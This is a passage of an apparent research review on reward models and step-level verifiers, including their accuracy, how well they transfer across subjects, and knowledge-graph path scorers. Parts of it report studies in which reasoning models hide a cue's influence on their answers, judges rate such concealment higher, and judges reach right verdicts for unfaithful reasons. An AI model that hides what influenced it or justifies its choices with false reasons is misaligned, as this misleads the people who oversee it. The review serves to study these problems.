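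One possible cause of the difference is that ordinary models are trained against reward models that score the whole response, and these may give lower scores to responses that disclose a cue's influence. To test this, Chua and Evans collected pairs of responses from the same model to the same question. Both responses gave the same answer, so a program that checks only answers would score them equally, but one disclosed the cue's influence and the other did not.

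The researchers had no access to the reward models that companies use, so they prompted GPT-4o to rate each response from 0 to 10 for following instructions. It rated the response that hid the cue higher in 63% of cases for Google's Gemini reasoning model and 71% for Alibaba's Qwen one. Their breakdown by cue gives higher rates, from 65% to 100%. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the two sets of figures must have been calculated differently, perhaps in how ties were counted. Some of the rates by cue also come from very few pairs of responses, with a margin of error as wide as 39 points.

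One of their examples shows why this matters for judging steps. The question asks which culture was known as the temple-mound builders, and the right answer is the Mississippian. The candid response says that Mississippian seems the best fit, then defers to the professor and picks Hohokam. The other response simply asserts that the Hohokam were associated with the mounds. A judge that prefers the second response prefers a false statement to a true one that is then abandoned for a bad reason.

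Chua and Evans call this indirect evidence, and it has several limitations. GPT-4o was a prompted judge, not a trained reward model. It also wasn't told that the answer had changed, so it might have judged a true admission to be made up. Two of the four cues came with an instruction not to be swayed, so responding honestly meant admitting to disobeying it, though the preference persisted for the other two cues. All the tasks were artificial.

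Length is another possible explanation. When Chua and Evans chose the shorter response in each pair, that response hid the cue 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. They treat this as a second pressure towards hiding influences, but if GPT-4o was rewarding brevity, length could also explain much of the first pressure. That would fit with Gemini 2.0 Pro's preference for short answers without backtracking, but the result would then have less to do with honesty.

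### Right choices for the wrong reasons

A generative judge explains its choice, so researchers can check its reasons as well as its verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compare them with the reasons that people gave. Their measure, rationale consistency, works as follows:

1. They take pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators explained their preferences. GPT-5 breaks each explanation into separate, concrete points, and the researchers keep examples with three to seven points.
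2. The judge picks a response and lists five reasons, the most important first.
3. Another language model scores how well each reason matches each human point, from 0 to 1. A reason can count towards only one point, so a single vague remark can't cover several.
4. The total for the best matching, divided by the number of human points, is the judge's score on that example.

In one example, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, of at most 100 characters each. Response A never names the product and exceeds the limit. Response B is better, and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both choose it. The reasons o3 gives match three of the four points humans made, including the missing name and the broken limit, while o3-mini's reasons match none. o3-mini praises B's emoji and notes its heading, "Under 100 Characters", but doesn't count the characters in either response.

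The same pattern held in a test of 19 models. Among them, o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on this measure. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", although their test does not show that the models intend to deceive.

A judge can give good reasons and still score low, because it gets no credit for a real flaw that the annotator failed to mention. A judge that gives five reasons also can't score more than 0.71 if the annotator made seven points. The comparison between judges is more reliable than the absolute scores. Two different matching models gave nearly identical scores, and the judges ranked similarly on a separate set of creative-writing examples with different annotators.

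*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses a simpler pass-or-fail version of this test. A language model extracts the main arguments from the human's critique and the judge's, ignoring minor complaints, and measures their overlap with an F1 score. The judge's critique passes if the score is above 0.5. The researchers used this test to identify the flawed explanations behind some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right choices.

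They tested the method on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. With Gemini 2.5 Pro comparing each critique to a human one, the method matched their labels on 45. When they asked Gemini whether each critique was sound without showing it the human critique, it matched only 36, so even a strong model was noticeably worse at judging reasons without a reference.

### What happens to the reasons in training

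The most important results in this group come from Wang and colleagues, who trained a judge on preference labels alone, rewarding it for choosing the response that people preferred, whatever reasons it gave. Its rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge seems to have checked details less because general impressions predicted the label about as well.

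Their remedy multiplies two scores. One is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. The other rewards reasons that match human points, with more credit if they come early in the list. Suppose there are four human points and the judge gives three reasons, two of which match. If the matching reasons come first and second, the score is (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50. If they come second and third, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.29. A wrong choice earns nothing either way. (When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge's verdicts began to contradict them.)

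With this reward, rationale consistency rose to 37.2% on HelpSteer3 but only to 25.3% on creative writing, barely above its starting value. Compared with training on choices alone, the reward also raised accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter one. When the researchers used the larger judge to train a policy, the policy's score on creative-writing prompts rose from 62.0% to 69.1%.

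*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also adds a bonus to the reward for sound reasons only when the choice is right. Few datasets include human critiques, so the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus for examples without them, and kept updating it as the judge's writing changed. Giving the bonus only to examples with human critiques did worse than giving no bonus at all.

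The full method modestly raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks, from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the second figure, but its seven results average 63.4%.) The difference was larger when the judge had to pick the best of eight programs. It reached 86.0%, compared with 75.0% for the judge trained without the bonus.

A third team has since found the same decline. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a judge that lists criteria, gives a verdict on each, and then makes a final choice. A judge that favours response A on every criterion and then picks A gets full marks whenever people preferred A, even if B was better on half the criteria. To discourage this, they trained a separate model to compare the responses on one criterion at a time, without access to the judge's other verdicts or its final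 choice. The judge earns a reward for agreeing with this model. A reference list of criteria also guides the judge during training.

| Training | Right final choice | Right verdict on single criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a larger model's evaluations | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| The same, then rewards for the final choice only | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| The same, then the full method | 76.7% | 65.8% |

Rewarding the judge for its final choice made it better at choosing but worse at the comparisons meant to justify the choice. This suggests that training a model on preferences between whole answers may not teach it to judge their parts.

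The three studies aren't fully independent, since they all take their human reasons from HelpSteer3 and have authors at Alibaba. They also examine a judge's reasons for preferring a response, not the steps of a mathematical solution. Still, their results contrast with TIPS, where training on final verdicts alone made a verifier much better at finding invalid steps. The results probably differ because a judge can often use length and style to guess which of two chat responses people liked, without checking anything.

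### Judges that reason before they choose

There is also evidence that training on whole-answer pairs can teach a judge something general about reasoning. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained several judges from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using pairs from UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, programming and logic problems. One judge was a standard Bradley-Terry model. Another wrote out its reasoning before choosing. To train this second judge, the researchers sampled several lines of reasoning for each pair, then used DPO to make those that led to the right choice more likely than those that led to the wrong one.

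On new pairs from UltraInteract, the Bradley-Terry model was slightly more accurate than the reasoning judge, at about 94% against 90.2%. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a separate benchmark, the reasoning judge scored 87.2% and the untrained Llama model 76.6%. The Bradley-Terry model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so what it had learned from UltraInteract was misleading on those questions.

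So the reasoning judge carried something over to new problems. The Bradley-Terry model learned from the same training pairs, so the difference came from having to write out the reasoning. The kind of reasoning also mattered. When a model that had been given the right choice wrote the training explanations, the resulting judge did just as well on UltraInteract but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect these explanations were too unlike what the judge would have written itself.

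Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, took this further by having the judge solve reasoning questions itself before evaluating the responses. The judge first classifies a question as reasoning or ordinary chat. For chat, it writes a list of criteria and compares the responses against them. For reasoning, it uses its own solution to evaluate the two responses. Training first teaches the judge to imitate explanations from stronger models, then rewards it for picking the preferred response.

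The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, chose correctly on 91.8% of the mathematics comparisons and 74.1% of the programming ones in RM-Bench. The previous best scores were 73% and 63%. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small differences in content without being distracted by style, and reward models that look excellent on RewardBench can do badly on it, as figures that Chen, Zhao and colleagues collected show:

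| Judge | RewardBench, reasoning | RM-Bench, mathematics | RM-Bench, programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (27B), gives only a score | 96.1% | 54.7% | 53.2% |
| InternLM2-Reward (20B), gives only a score | 95.8% | 66.8% | 56.7% |
| RM-R1 (7B), built on a general model | 86.7% | 67.0% | 54.6% |
| RM-R1 (7B), built on a reasoning model | 87.0% | 83.9% | 56.2% |

Skywork-Reward, which was trained on preference pairs, was barely better than chance at telling good mathematics from bad on RM-Bench. The two benchmarks contain different problems, so style may not explain the whole drop. But the result makes it hard to treat a score of 96.1% on the other benchmark as proof that a reward model follows the reasoning.

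The last two rows of the table suggest that some of RM-R1's skill comes from the model it was built on. Both judges have the same number of parameters and were trained on preferences, but the one built on a model that had already learned to reason from 800,000 examples scored 17 points higher in mathematics. Preference training may have taught the judges to apply an ability they already had, much as TIPS seemed to do with step checking.

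A judge that solves a problem and then chooses correctly hasn't necessarily checked the solution's reasoning. In the pen problem, a judge of this kind would work out that the change is £8, which matches the faulty solution's answer. It is also instructed to consider the quality of the reasoning, but its training reward depends only on its final choice. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 built on a reasoning model gave flawed explanations for 44% of its right choices.

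### Scoring the steps themselves

Very few published tests run a preference-trained reward model on solutions with labelled steps. In the most direct one, Nikulkov (2026, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*) trained standard Bradley-Terry models of several sizes on Skywork's general preference pairs. Their scores identified the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time at the end of a response, but only 48% to 60% of the time halfway through.

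The training method may explain that result, since the standard recipe trains only the score at the last token and leaves earlier scores unconstrained. Nikulkov added two penalties to the training, one for scores that differ from the final score and one for jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. For the largest model, accuracy halfway through the response rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, with no loss of accuracy at the end. The preference data therefore contained information that a model could use partway through a response. Some of that information may concern style, however, since half a response is usually enough to show whether it is well organised or rude.

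In one example, a response lists the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, but gives 10 instead of 8. The standard model's score fluctuates throughout. With the two penalties, the score drops sharply at the 10 and then partly recovers. A step-level verifier should behave this way, but the sequence is so well known that recognising the mistake takes little reasoning.

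The results on ProcessBench are much less encouraging. Nikulkov's method had an average first-error F1 of 23.7 when trained on the preference pairs and 44.9 when trained on mathematical solutions labelled by their final answers. Both scores are far below the 78.3 of Zhang and colleagues' largest PRM. The lower score is direct evidence against using a general preference model to find errors. It doesn't show that the preference labels caused the low score, because the two training sets also differed in subject, and general preference pairs may contain little mathematics.

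A better experiment would use the same mathematical solutions and vary only the labels. Annotators would mark which solution in each pair they preferred, without an answer key. A program would mark which final answers were right, and experts would mark the first error in each solution. Researchers could train a separate copy of the same base model on each set of labels and test how well all three find errors. To test the preference model fairly, they should cut each solution off after every step and add the usual end marker, since that is where the model learned to give a score.

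The test should also pair sound solutions with copies that contain one false step but have the same answer, length and style. A model that responds to reasoning should give the flawed copy a lower score, starting at the false step. Developers would have good grounds for using the preference-trained model on steps if it did this about as well as the outcome-trained model, but not if it could separate solutions only when their answers or styles differed.

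Part of this needs no new training. RM-R1 is public, so anyone could prompt it to identify the first wrong step in the ProcessBench solutions.

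## Whether step-level verifiers work outside the subject they were trained on

Nearly all the step-level verifiers described so far were trained on mathematics, mostly at school or competition level. Someone who wants to check a legal argument or a diagnosis needs to know whether they also work in other subjects. There is much better evidence about how they perform on harder mathematics than on other subjects, because the large sets of solutions with expert-marked errors are mathematical.

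### Harder problems in mathematics

ProcessBench, the set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error, takes its problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets that go up to olympiad level, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics read each one, and if they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more to get three matching verdicts. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts never agreed, so the set probably leaves out the cases hardest to judge.

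When they tested existing judges in 2024, nearly all of them did worse on the hardest problems than on the easiest, but some lost far more than others. The figures are first-error F1:

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM (7B) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork PRM (7B) | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K (7B) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
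| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The Skywork PRM scored slightly higher than the one trained on human labels on grade-school problems, but less than half as high as that PRM on olympiad problems. The test may exaggerate Skywork's weakness on hard problems, because Zheng and colleagues set its threshold to maximise its F1 on GSM8K, and a threshold that suits easy problems may suit hard ones badly. But Math-Shepherd, for which they set no such threshold, also lost half its score.

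Harder problems have solutions that are longer and harder for experts to judge. Among flawed solutions kept in the set, the first three experts agreed on 67% for GSM8K and 48% for Omni-MATH. But o1-mini lost only 11 points between the easiest and hardest problems, so length and doubtful labels can't account for most of the PRMs' decline.

The best models now have little room to improve on this test. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) got average scores between 79.8 and 84.9 from four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A 4-billion-parameter model that they trained on PRM800K to write out its checks scored 83.0, and the thinking model trained with TIPS scored 85.2. None of these matches the 87.9 that o1-mini averaged in 2024. Since o1-mini is unlikely to be better at mathematics than these models, the remaining differences probably come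 more from prompts and borderline labels than from skill.

A PRM that does better than another at one level of difficulty doesn't always do better at the others. The PRM in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* beat one of Qwen's PRMs by 4.2% on the MATH problems, but Qwen's did better overall.

### Which mistakes PRMs miss

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, built a test that separates different kinds of mistake, which ProcessBench does not do. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to insert a particular fault, such as a redundant step, a contradiction, a missing condition or a theorem that doesn't apply. One category has no fault and checks whether a PRM accepts several correct solutions to the same problem. The test has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved more than 92% of the changes.

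The main score combines F1 on sound steps with F1 on faulty ones, and random guessing gets 50. People scored 83.8. The best models in early 2025, o1-mini and a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, both scored 68.8, though o1-mini was tested on only a sample of the questions. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 68.2, and Math-Shepherd scored 47.0. Some PRMs accepted almost every step, such as ReasonEval-7B, which accepted 95.5% of the sound steps but caught only 21.2% of the faulty ones.

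Some of the weak performance comes from redundant steps, which are usually valid. The large Qwen PRM scored 50.4 on these, no better than guessing, but 73.7 on steps that contradict established facts. A PRM that learned to judge validity would accept most redundant steps even if it were good at finding errors.

The same mismatch may explain why weaker and stronger judges score similarly on PRMBench. In 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured how often judges found the first faulty step in that benchmark. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model found it 42.5% of the time, and the best of the four commercial models only 48.6%. Those models differ by about 10 points on ProcessBench and by more than 30 on tests with proofs. Redundant and circular steps account for about a quarter of PRMBench, and a judge that checks for incorrect steps will tend to accept them, however capable it is.

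### From short answers to proofs

PRM800K's solutions all lead to a short final answer, which proofs don't have. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested whether a verifier trained on one kind of solution could judge the other. To get labelled proofs, they used the proof assistant Lean:

1. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof in ordinary prose and pairs each step with a line of Lean. It never sees Lean's response, so it can't repair its mistakes.
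2. Lean checks the lines in order. Every step before the first failure gets the label "correct", and the failed step and all later ones get "incorrect".
3. A second model reads Lean's error message and decides whether the mathematics or only the code was at fault. The researchers drop proofs in which only the code was wrong and the second model can't repair it.

The verifier trains on the prose and the labels, and never receives any Lean. The finished dataset has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labelled steps.

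Lean checks code exactly, but these labels can still be wrong because a sound sentence can be paired with a bad line of code. In a blind check before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 disputed the label on 1 of 52 proofs marked correct, but found an error in only 27 of 47 marked incorrect. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that mostly concerned code. In the two largest categories that remained, Opus still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

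They trained two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model, one on these proofs and one on PRM800K, with the same method and number of updates:

| Judge | ProcessBench, F1 | Hard2Verify, balanced accuracy | IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean-labelled proofs | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
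| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench contain difficult open-ended problems, and those in IMO-GradingBench are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on correct solutions and the accuracy on incorrect ones. Output that a program can't read counts as wrong, so a judge can score below 50%. Some of the improvement on Hard2Verify may therefore come from better formatting.

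A step-level verifier can be good at checking one kind of mathematics and close to useless on another. Training on PRM800K helped a lot on ProcessBench, whose problems are similar, and very little on olympiad proofs. Training on proofs did the reverse. When choosing among 16 olympiad proofs, the verifier trained on PRM800K picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice. It accepted about 79% of all the proofs, though only 30% were correct. The verifier trained on proofs picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, which isn't much better.

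Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so their experiment can't show that Lean's labels caused the gains on proofs. The style of the training data may have mattered more than the source of the labels.

### Law, history and the sciences

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested mathematics PRMs on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer up to 150 questions per subject many times, and chose an answer by weighted majority vote, which adds up the PRM's scores for all the solutions that reach each answer. A PRM that gave every solution the same score would leave the ordinary majority vote unchanged, so any gain over that vote is the PRM's contribution. With 16 solutions per question, the gains in percentage points were:

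| Subject | Majority vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with a Qwen mathematics PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.38% | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | −0.13 | +0.34 |

The PRMs helped where answers depend on calculation and made almost no difference elsewhere. In law, the gain of 1.3 points amounts to about two of the 145 questions.

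To train a PRM for all 14 subjects, Zeng and colleagues generated about 84,000 solutions to other MMLU-Pro questions and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model look for the first bad step in each. They gave the model the right answer and detailed definitions of good and bad steps. When they checked a small sample by hand, they agreed with its verdict on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had faulted. Without the answer and definitions, agreement on the passed solutions fell to 7%.

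The resulting model, VersaPRM, beat the mathematics PRMs in every subject. The paper highlights law, where it reports a gain over majority voting of 7.9% for VersaPRM and 1.3% for the Qwen PRM. The 1.3% is doubtful, because the table above gives the Qwen PRM a gain of only 0.35 points and Math-Shepherd 1.31. Either the paper used a different number of solutions for this comparison or it quoted Math-Shepherd's figure by mistake, but VersaPRM's lead is large in both cases.

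VersaPRM might have improved only because it got used to the format of MMLU-Pro questions. To check this, Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM on only the mathematics part of their data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The PRM trained on the mixed sample did better, even slightly better in mathematics, so variety does seem to matter. But VersaPRM had seen training questions from every subject in the test, so its success shows that a PRM can learn to handle law without showing that skill in other subjects carries over to it.

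### From mathematics to code

A study at a 2026 conference seems to contradict these results. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming, both from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and used them to choose among programs. These are the average results over the study's four programming benchmarks:

| Model that wrote the programs | Single attempt | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
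|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics PRM did at least as well as the code PRM with all three models. Three differences between the studies might explain the apparent conflict.

The difference in results is probably mostly due to the task. Programming is close to mathematics, and the mathematics PRM beat majority voting on programming by 1.1 to 4.7 points, similar to what Zeng and colleagues found in physics and chemistry. Neither study found a mathematics PRM that helped much with history questions.

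The baselines also differ. Chen and colleagues base their conclusion on a comparison with a code PRM, and matching that PRM is impressive only if it is good. A language model wrote the code PRM's step labels, while the mathematics PRM's data included human labels from PRM800K. Majority voting is also a weaker baseline for programming than for multiple-choice questions, because correct programs rarely have the same text, which makes matching answers harder to count.

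The difference in measure can't explain the conflict, because it would have the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues used best-of-N, which relies entirely on the PRM. When Zeng and colleagues switched from weighted voting to best-of-N, the mathematics PRMs did worse, and no longer beat majority voting even in subjects close to mathematics. Model size might matter more. A 72-billion-parameter model has been trained on a great deal of code before it becomes a PRM, and the PRMs that did badly in law were much smaller. Running the 72-billion-parameter mathematics PRM on the law questions would go far towards showing whether size is the reason.

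It is also unclear what carried over. Chen and colleagues measured activity inside a language model and found that the mathematics and code answers their PRMs selected resembled each other more than unselected answers did. In their example, responses that stop to reconsider get higher scores. A preference for answers that double-check themselves would help in both subjects, even if the PRMs couldn't find the faulty step.

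### Four kinds of verifier in 14 subjects

Zeng and colleagues tested only PRMs that give a number for each step. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the same data to compare four kinds of verifier, all built on the same base model. The scoring ORM and scoring PRM only give numbers, and the PRM's lowest step score becomes the solution's score. Of the two generative verifiers, the writing ORM checks the solution as a whole, while the writing PRM goes step by step and stops at the first step it judges wrong.

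For the two writing verifiers, the score is the probability of a final "yes", averaged over several written checks.

In mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels, the results followed the familiar pattern, with the scoring PRM beating the scoring ORM and both writing verifiers beating the scoring ones. But with all 14 subjects and model-written step labels, the scoring PRM was only about as good as the scoring ORM, and the writing PRM came last. The writing ORM did best overall and had no notable weak subject. Lee and colleagues found the same results with two other base models.

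They also tested the verifiers on exams that had supplied no training questions. The writing ORM again did best on a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and law exams, both writing verifiers clearly beat both scoring ones. The writing ORM beat the writing PRM on answers from one policy and roughly matched it on answers from another. The writing ORM's main drawback is that it took more than 100 times as long per solution as a scoring model.

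Lee and colleagues attribute part of the PRMs' poor performance to wrong labels. Zeng and colleagues estimate that only about 75% of the solutions in this data are labeled correctly. To test the effect of wrong labels, Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K. The scoring PRM got much worse, but the writing PRM held up well, so wrong labels alone can't explain why the writing PRM came last.

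The researchers have another explanation for that. They kept a written check as training data only if its verdicts matched the labels, which for the writing PRM meant every step up to the first error. Checks of long solutions rarely passed, so it trained on shorter solutions than those in the test. It gained less over majority voting in subjects where this length mismatch was larger (a correlation of −0.63). When the researchers relabelled the data with a stronger model and loosened the filter, more examples survived, but the mismatch barely shrank and the results didn't improve. The explanation is plausible, but it still rests on a correlation across 14 subjects.

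### How errors add up over a long solution

The other part of their explanation is solution length. Suppose a PRM judges each step correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would judge every step correctly in 77% of 5-step solutions, 60% of 10-step solutions and 36% of 20-step solutions. If the lowest step score determines the solution's score, one false alarm is enough to give a sound solution a low score. These figures are only illustrative because real mistakes aren't independent. A PRM that misreads the question, for example, may misjudge many steps of the same solution.

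Lee and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about PRMs whose step scores are multiplied together. It concerns the gap between the logarithm of the PRM's score for a solution and the logarithm of the true chance that the solution is correct. For a solution with T steps,

average squared gap ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

Here σ² is the average variance of the error that each step adds to the logarithm. Errors within a window of k steps may partly cancel, and ρ limits how much. If σ² is 0.01, k is 2 and ρ is 0.001, each step adds at least 0.006 to the squared gap. After 20 steps the gap squared is at least 0.12, so the PRM's score is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. For an ORM, the corresponding theorem gives a limit that doesn't grow with length.

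The contrast is weaker than it sounds. The theorem for ORMs assumes that the spread of their errors has a limit that doesn't depend on length, which is most of what the theorem is meant to show. The experiments also use the lowest step score instead of the product. The data do support the claim that PRMs judged long solutions worse than ORMs did. But across subjects, the correlation between average length and the gain over majority voting was strong only for the writing PRM, at −0.61, compared with −0.06 for the scoring PRM.

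Lee and colleagues also argue that PRMs fail when a solution makes a mistake and then recovers. They tested this on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that have a wrong step but a right answer, and the ORMs did much better. However, the test counts a verifier as right if it accepts these solutions. Some of them may contain real recoveries, but in others two errors may cancel out, as in the pen problem. A PRM is right to reject those.

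The comparison gives good reasons to use a writing ORM for choosing answers in a mixture of subjects, but it doesn't show which verifier is best at finding the faulty step in a legal argument, because only a language model had marked those steps.

### Training for transfer

VersaPRM trains on a mix of subjects, which requires questions with known answers in each one. ContextPRM instead trains on coherence between steps, meaning whether each step fits with what came before, rather than on facts about the subject. That skill might well carry over to new subjects, since a contradiction looks much the same in history as in physics. But a coherent argument can still start from a false claim, as this one does: "In England, people can sell land by a spoken agreement. Ann and Bob made a spoken agreement for her field. So the sale is binding." Each step fits the one before, but the conclusion is wrong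 because the first sentence misstates the law, which requires a written contract.

Planning problems can supply exact labels without human annotators. If the task is to stack blocks in a certain order, a program can check each move for validity (whether it is legal) and progress (whether the goal is still within reach), and it can produce as many labels as needed. The weakness is that a planning puzzle states all its rules, while a doctor or lawyer has to know which rules apply.

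Another option is to rely on a general model's broad knowledge. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a general-purpose verifier that chooses among several possible actions at each step of a task. With nine candidates per step instead of one, the success rate rose by 7 points to 55.7% on TauBench and by 4.5 points to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, both tests for AI agents. The verifier's choices helped, but the success rate doesn't measure how often it judged individual steps correctly.

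### Formal labels and a bound on transfer

FOVER is the most ambitious attempt at transfer. It trains PRMs on formal logic and theorem proving, with labels from the formal tools Z3 and Isabelle, and tests them on reasoning in ordinary language. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) reports that using FOVER to choose among five answers gave an average accuracy of 69.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 66.8% for a PRM trained on PRM800K. On ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 78.9% with FOVER and 76.3% with the PRM800K model.

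Rahman and Alsharari's main aim is to explain this transfer mathematically. In simplified form, their theorem says that with high probability

error on the new task ≤ error on the training data + Δ + D × (1 + 2L) + terms for sample size and model complexity

Δ is the share of labels that the formal tool gets wrong. L measures how sharply the PRM's score can change when a step changes slightly. D is the total variation distance between the steps in the two tasks, which is 0 if both tasks produce the same steps equally often and 1 if they have no steps in common.

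The theorem assumes that errors are on a scale from 0 to 1 and that similar steps get similar labels. The second assumption is awkward for arithmetic, where "4 × 3 = 12" and "4 × 3 = 14" look almost identical. Because D compares only the steps, the proof also needs a given step to have the same correct label in both tasks, which the paper doesn't list as an assumption. This can fail in law, where "So the contract is void" may follow in one country and not in another.

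For distant subjects, the bound is too loose to be useful. If a program can tell whether a step came from a formal proof or a legal essay with 95% accuracy on an even mixture of the two, D must be at least 0.9. The theorem then guarantees only that the verifier's error rate is below some number larger than 0.9, whereas tossing a coin would give an error rate of about 0.5.

The bounds reported in the paper look much tighter, but they don't fit the formula. As D goes from 0.05 to 0.30, the reported bound rises from 0.168 to 0.252 and the measured error from 0.082 to 0.103. If nothing else changes, raising D by 0.25 should raise the bound by at least 0.25, but it rises by only 0.084. The same table lists a transfer accuracy of 78.6% next to the error of 0.082. That accuracy implies an error of 0.214, which is above the bound of 0.168. If the two columns measure the same thing, the bound is false.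 Otherwise, it isn't clear which column the theorem covers.

The paper's results also list VeriBound as if it were a PRM slightly more accurate than FOVER, but VeriBound is a bound and can't change a PRM's verdicts. These problems are a reason to also distrust the paper's figures for FOVER. A more convincing test would measure D for each pair of tasks, for instance by training a classifier to tell their steps apart, and then check whether PRMs do worse where D is larger.

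## Whether knowledge-graph constraints improve a learned judge

Developers can train a judge on paths from a knowledge graph instead of relying on one trained on mathematics or chat to handle chains of triples. Such a judge takes both the question and the path as input, so it can score paths that nobody has stored. This distinguishes it from a computed path reward such as Kansal and Jha's, or the one in *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026), which gives credit for words that match a stored path, but only when the answer is right. Several groups report gains from learned judges of this kind, but it is often hard to tell whether the graph's structure produced those gains.

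### Training a scorer on damaged paths

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DPRM*, trained two scorers from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one for graph paths and one for reasoning in ordinary text. The path scorer learns from pairs of paths for the same question. A larger language model writes the true path after seeing the question, the known answer and some triples from the graph. It also writes a false path with one of three faults, which would look like this for the question about where Marie Curie's husband was born:

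| Path | First triple | Second triple |
|---|---|---|
| True | (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie) | (Pierre Curie, place of birth, Paris) |
| Wrong entity | (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie) | (Pierre Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) |
| Wrong relation | (Marie Curie, sibling, Pierre Curie) | (Pierre Curie, place of birth, Paris) |
| Broken link | (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie) | (Irène Curie, place of birth, Paris) |

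Both triples in the last row are true and the path ends in the right city, but the second triple starts from the couple's daughter, whom the first doesn't mention. A scorer can reject this path only by noticing how the triples connect, which is a matter of topology. (A program could do the same by comparing two names.)

The score is an implicit process reward, calculated as the log ratio of two models' probabilities, and Wang and colleagues train it with DPO. The text scorer works the same way, but its false examples contain a wrong statement, a missing step or an irrelevant step. Each scorer then also trains on the other's data. A language model turns the path pairs into sentences for the text scorer and extracts triples from the written reasoning for the path scorer.

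To answer a question, the system alternates between the graph and the text:

1. A text-matching model finds the 25 triples closest in meaning to the question and the latest text step.
2. A language model proposes eight triples for the next hop, rewriting them where necessary so that they start at an entity in that text step. The path scorer keeps the best one.
3. The language model uses that triple to write eight versions of the next text step, and the text scorer keeps the best one.
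4. The cycle runs up to four times, after which the language model answers from the finished path and text.

The rewriting in the second stage makes it harder to tell what the path scorer contributes. If the language model rewrites the candidates correctly, each one already starts at the right entity, and the scorer will rarely receive the broken links it has learned to reject. The procedure also doesn't check that a rewritten triple is still in the graph.

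### What the graph-trained scorer adds

Wang and colleagues compared their path scorer with existing reward models on two sets of questions about Freebase: ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions need up to four hops, and WebQSP, whose questions need one or two.
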